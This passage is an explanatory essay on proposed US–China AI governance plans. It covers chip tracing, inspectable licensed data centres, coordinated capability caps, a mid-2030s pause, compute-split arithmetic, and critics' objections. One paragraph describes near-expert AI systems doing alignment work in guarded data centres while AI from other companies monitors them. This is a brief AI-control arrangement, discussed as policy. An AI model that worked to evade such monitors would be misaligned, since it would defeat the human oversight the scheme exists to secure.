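Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the agreement, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through customer records. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The new and traced chips all go to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. Neither side has to trust the other, because a side that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence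 explosion with them.

Companies continue to train and sell AI, but both countries limit its capability and raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts. Many of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AI from other companies and countries monitors them. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause continues. Developers also have to publish how they train their models, which would help outsiders find faults.

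Even during the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid jobs, and a public dividend would support everyone. People would depend on commercial AI more than in almost any other scenario. The plan addresses part of this danger by making new data centres easy to destroy, because the computing power built under the agreement would otherwise make a renewed race much faster if the agreement collapsed. One proposal is for the United States to build data centres in Mongolia and China to build them in Canada, where the other side could disable them without starting a war.

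Kokotajlo's team suggests that, as an early step, governments could require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing for customers and 20 per cent for research. On its own, this might not slow research for long. In the earlier example, each chip that served customers paid for 2.5 chips the next year. A company that started with 100,000 chips and used 60 per cent for customers would have 40,000 research chips in the first year and 135,000 in the fourth. At 80 per cent, it would have only 20,000 in the first year but 160,000 in the fourth, because its revenue would grow faster. Governments would also have to limit the total number of chips, as the full plan does.

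Hobbhahn asks much less of governments than the AI Futures Project does. He lists what they lack, including officials who understand AI, well-funded institutes with a strong mandate, and a last-resort plan for a president to break a deadlock. He offers no programme for filling these gaps, because he cannot tell which danger will come first, but he recommends projects that could reduce risk within a year. AI 2040 asks for a treaty, foreign inspectors in data centres, limits on economic growth and an income for nearly everyone. Its planners put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even if it did.

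One reader of AI 2040, commenting in the AI Futures Project discussion, thinks researchers might publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres useless. This reader wants governments to restrict the spread of research, while the plan favours openness. Kokotajlo replied that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader doubts that politicians would connect AI with China policy as the plan requires, and expects a frightened government to nationalise the companies instead.

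Timing may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Alexander says the equipment for checking what happens inside data centres would take one or two years to get ready, but in Hobbhahn's scenario the whole transition to superintelligence may take only six months. A government that waited for a crisis before ordering the equipment could reach an agreement with China but be unable to verify it.
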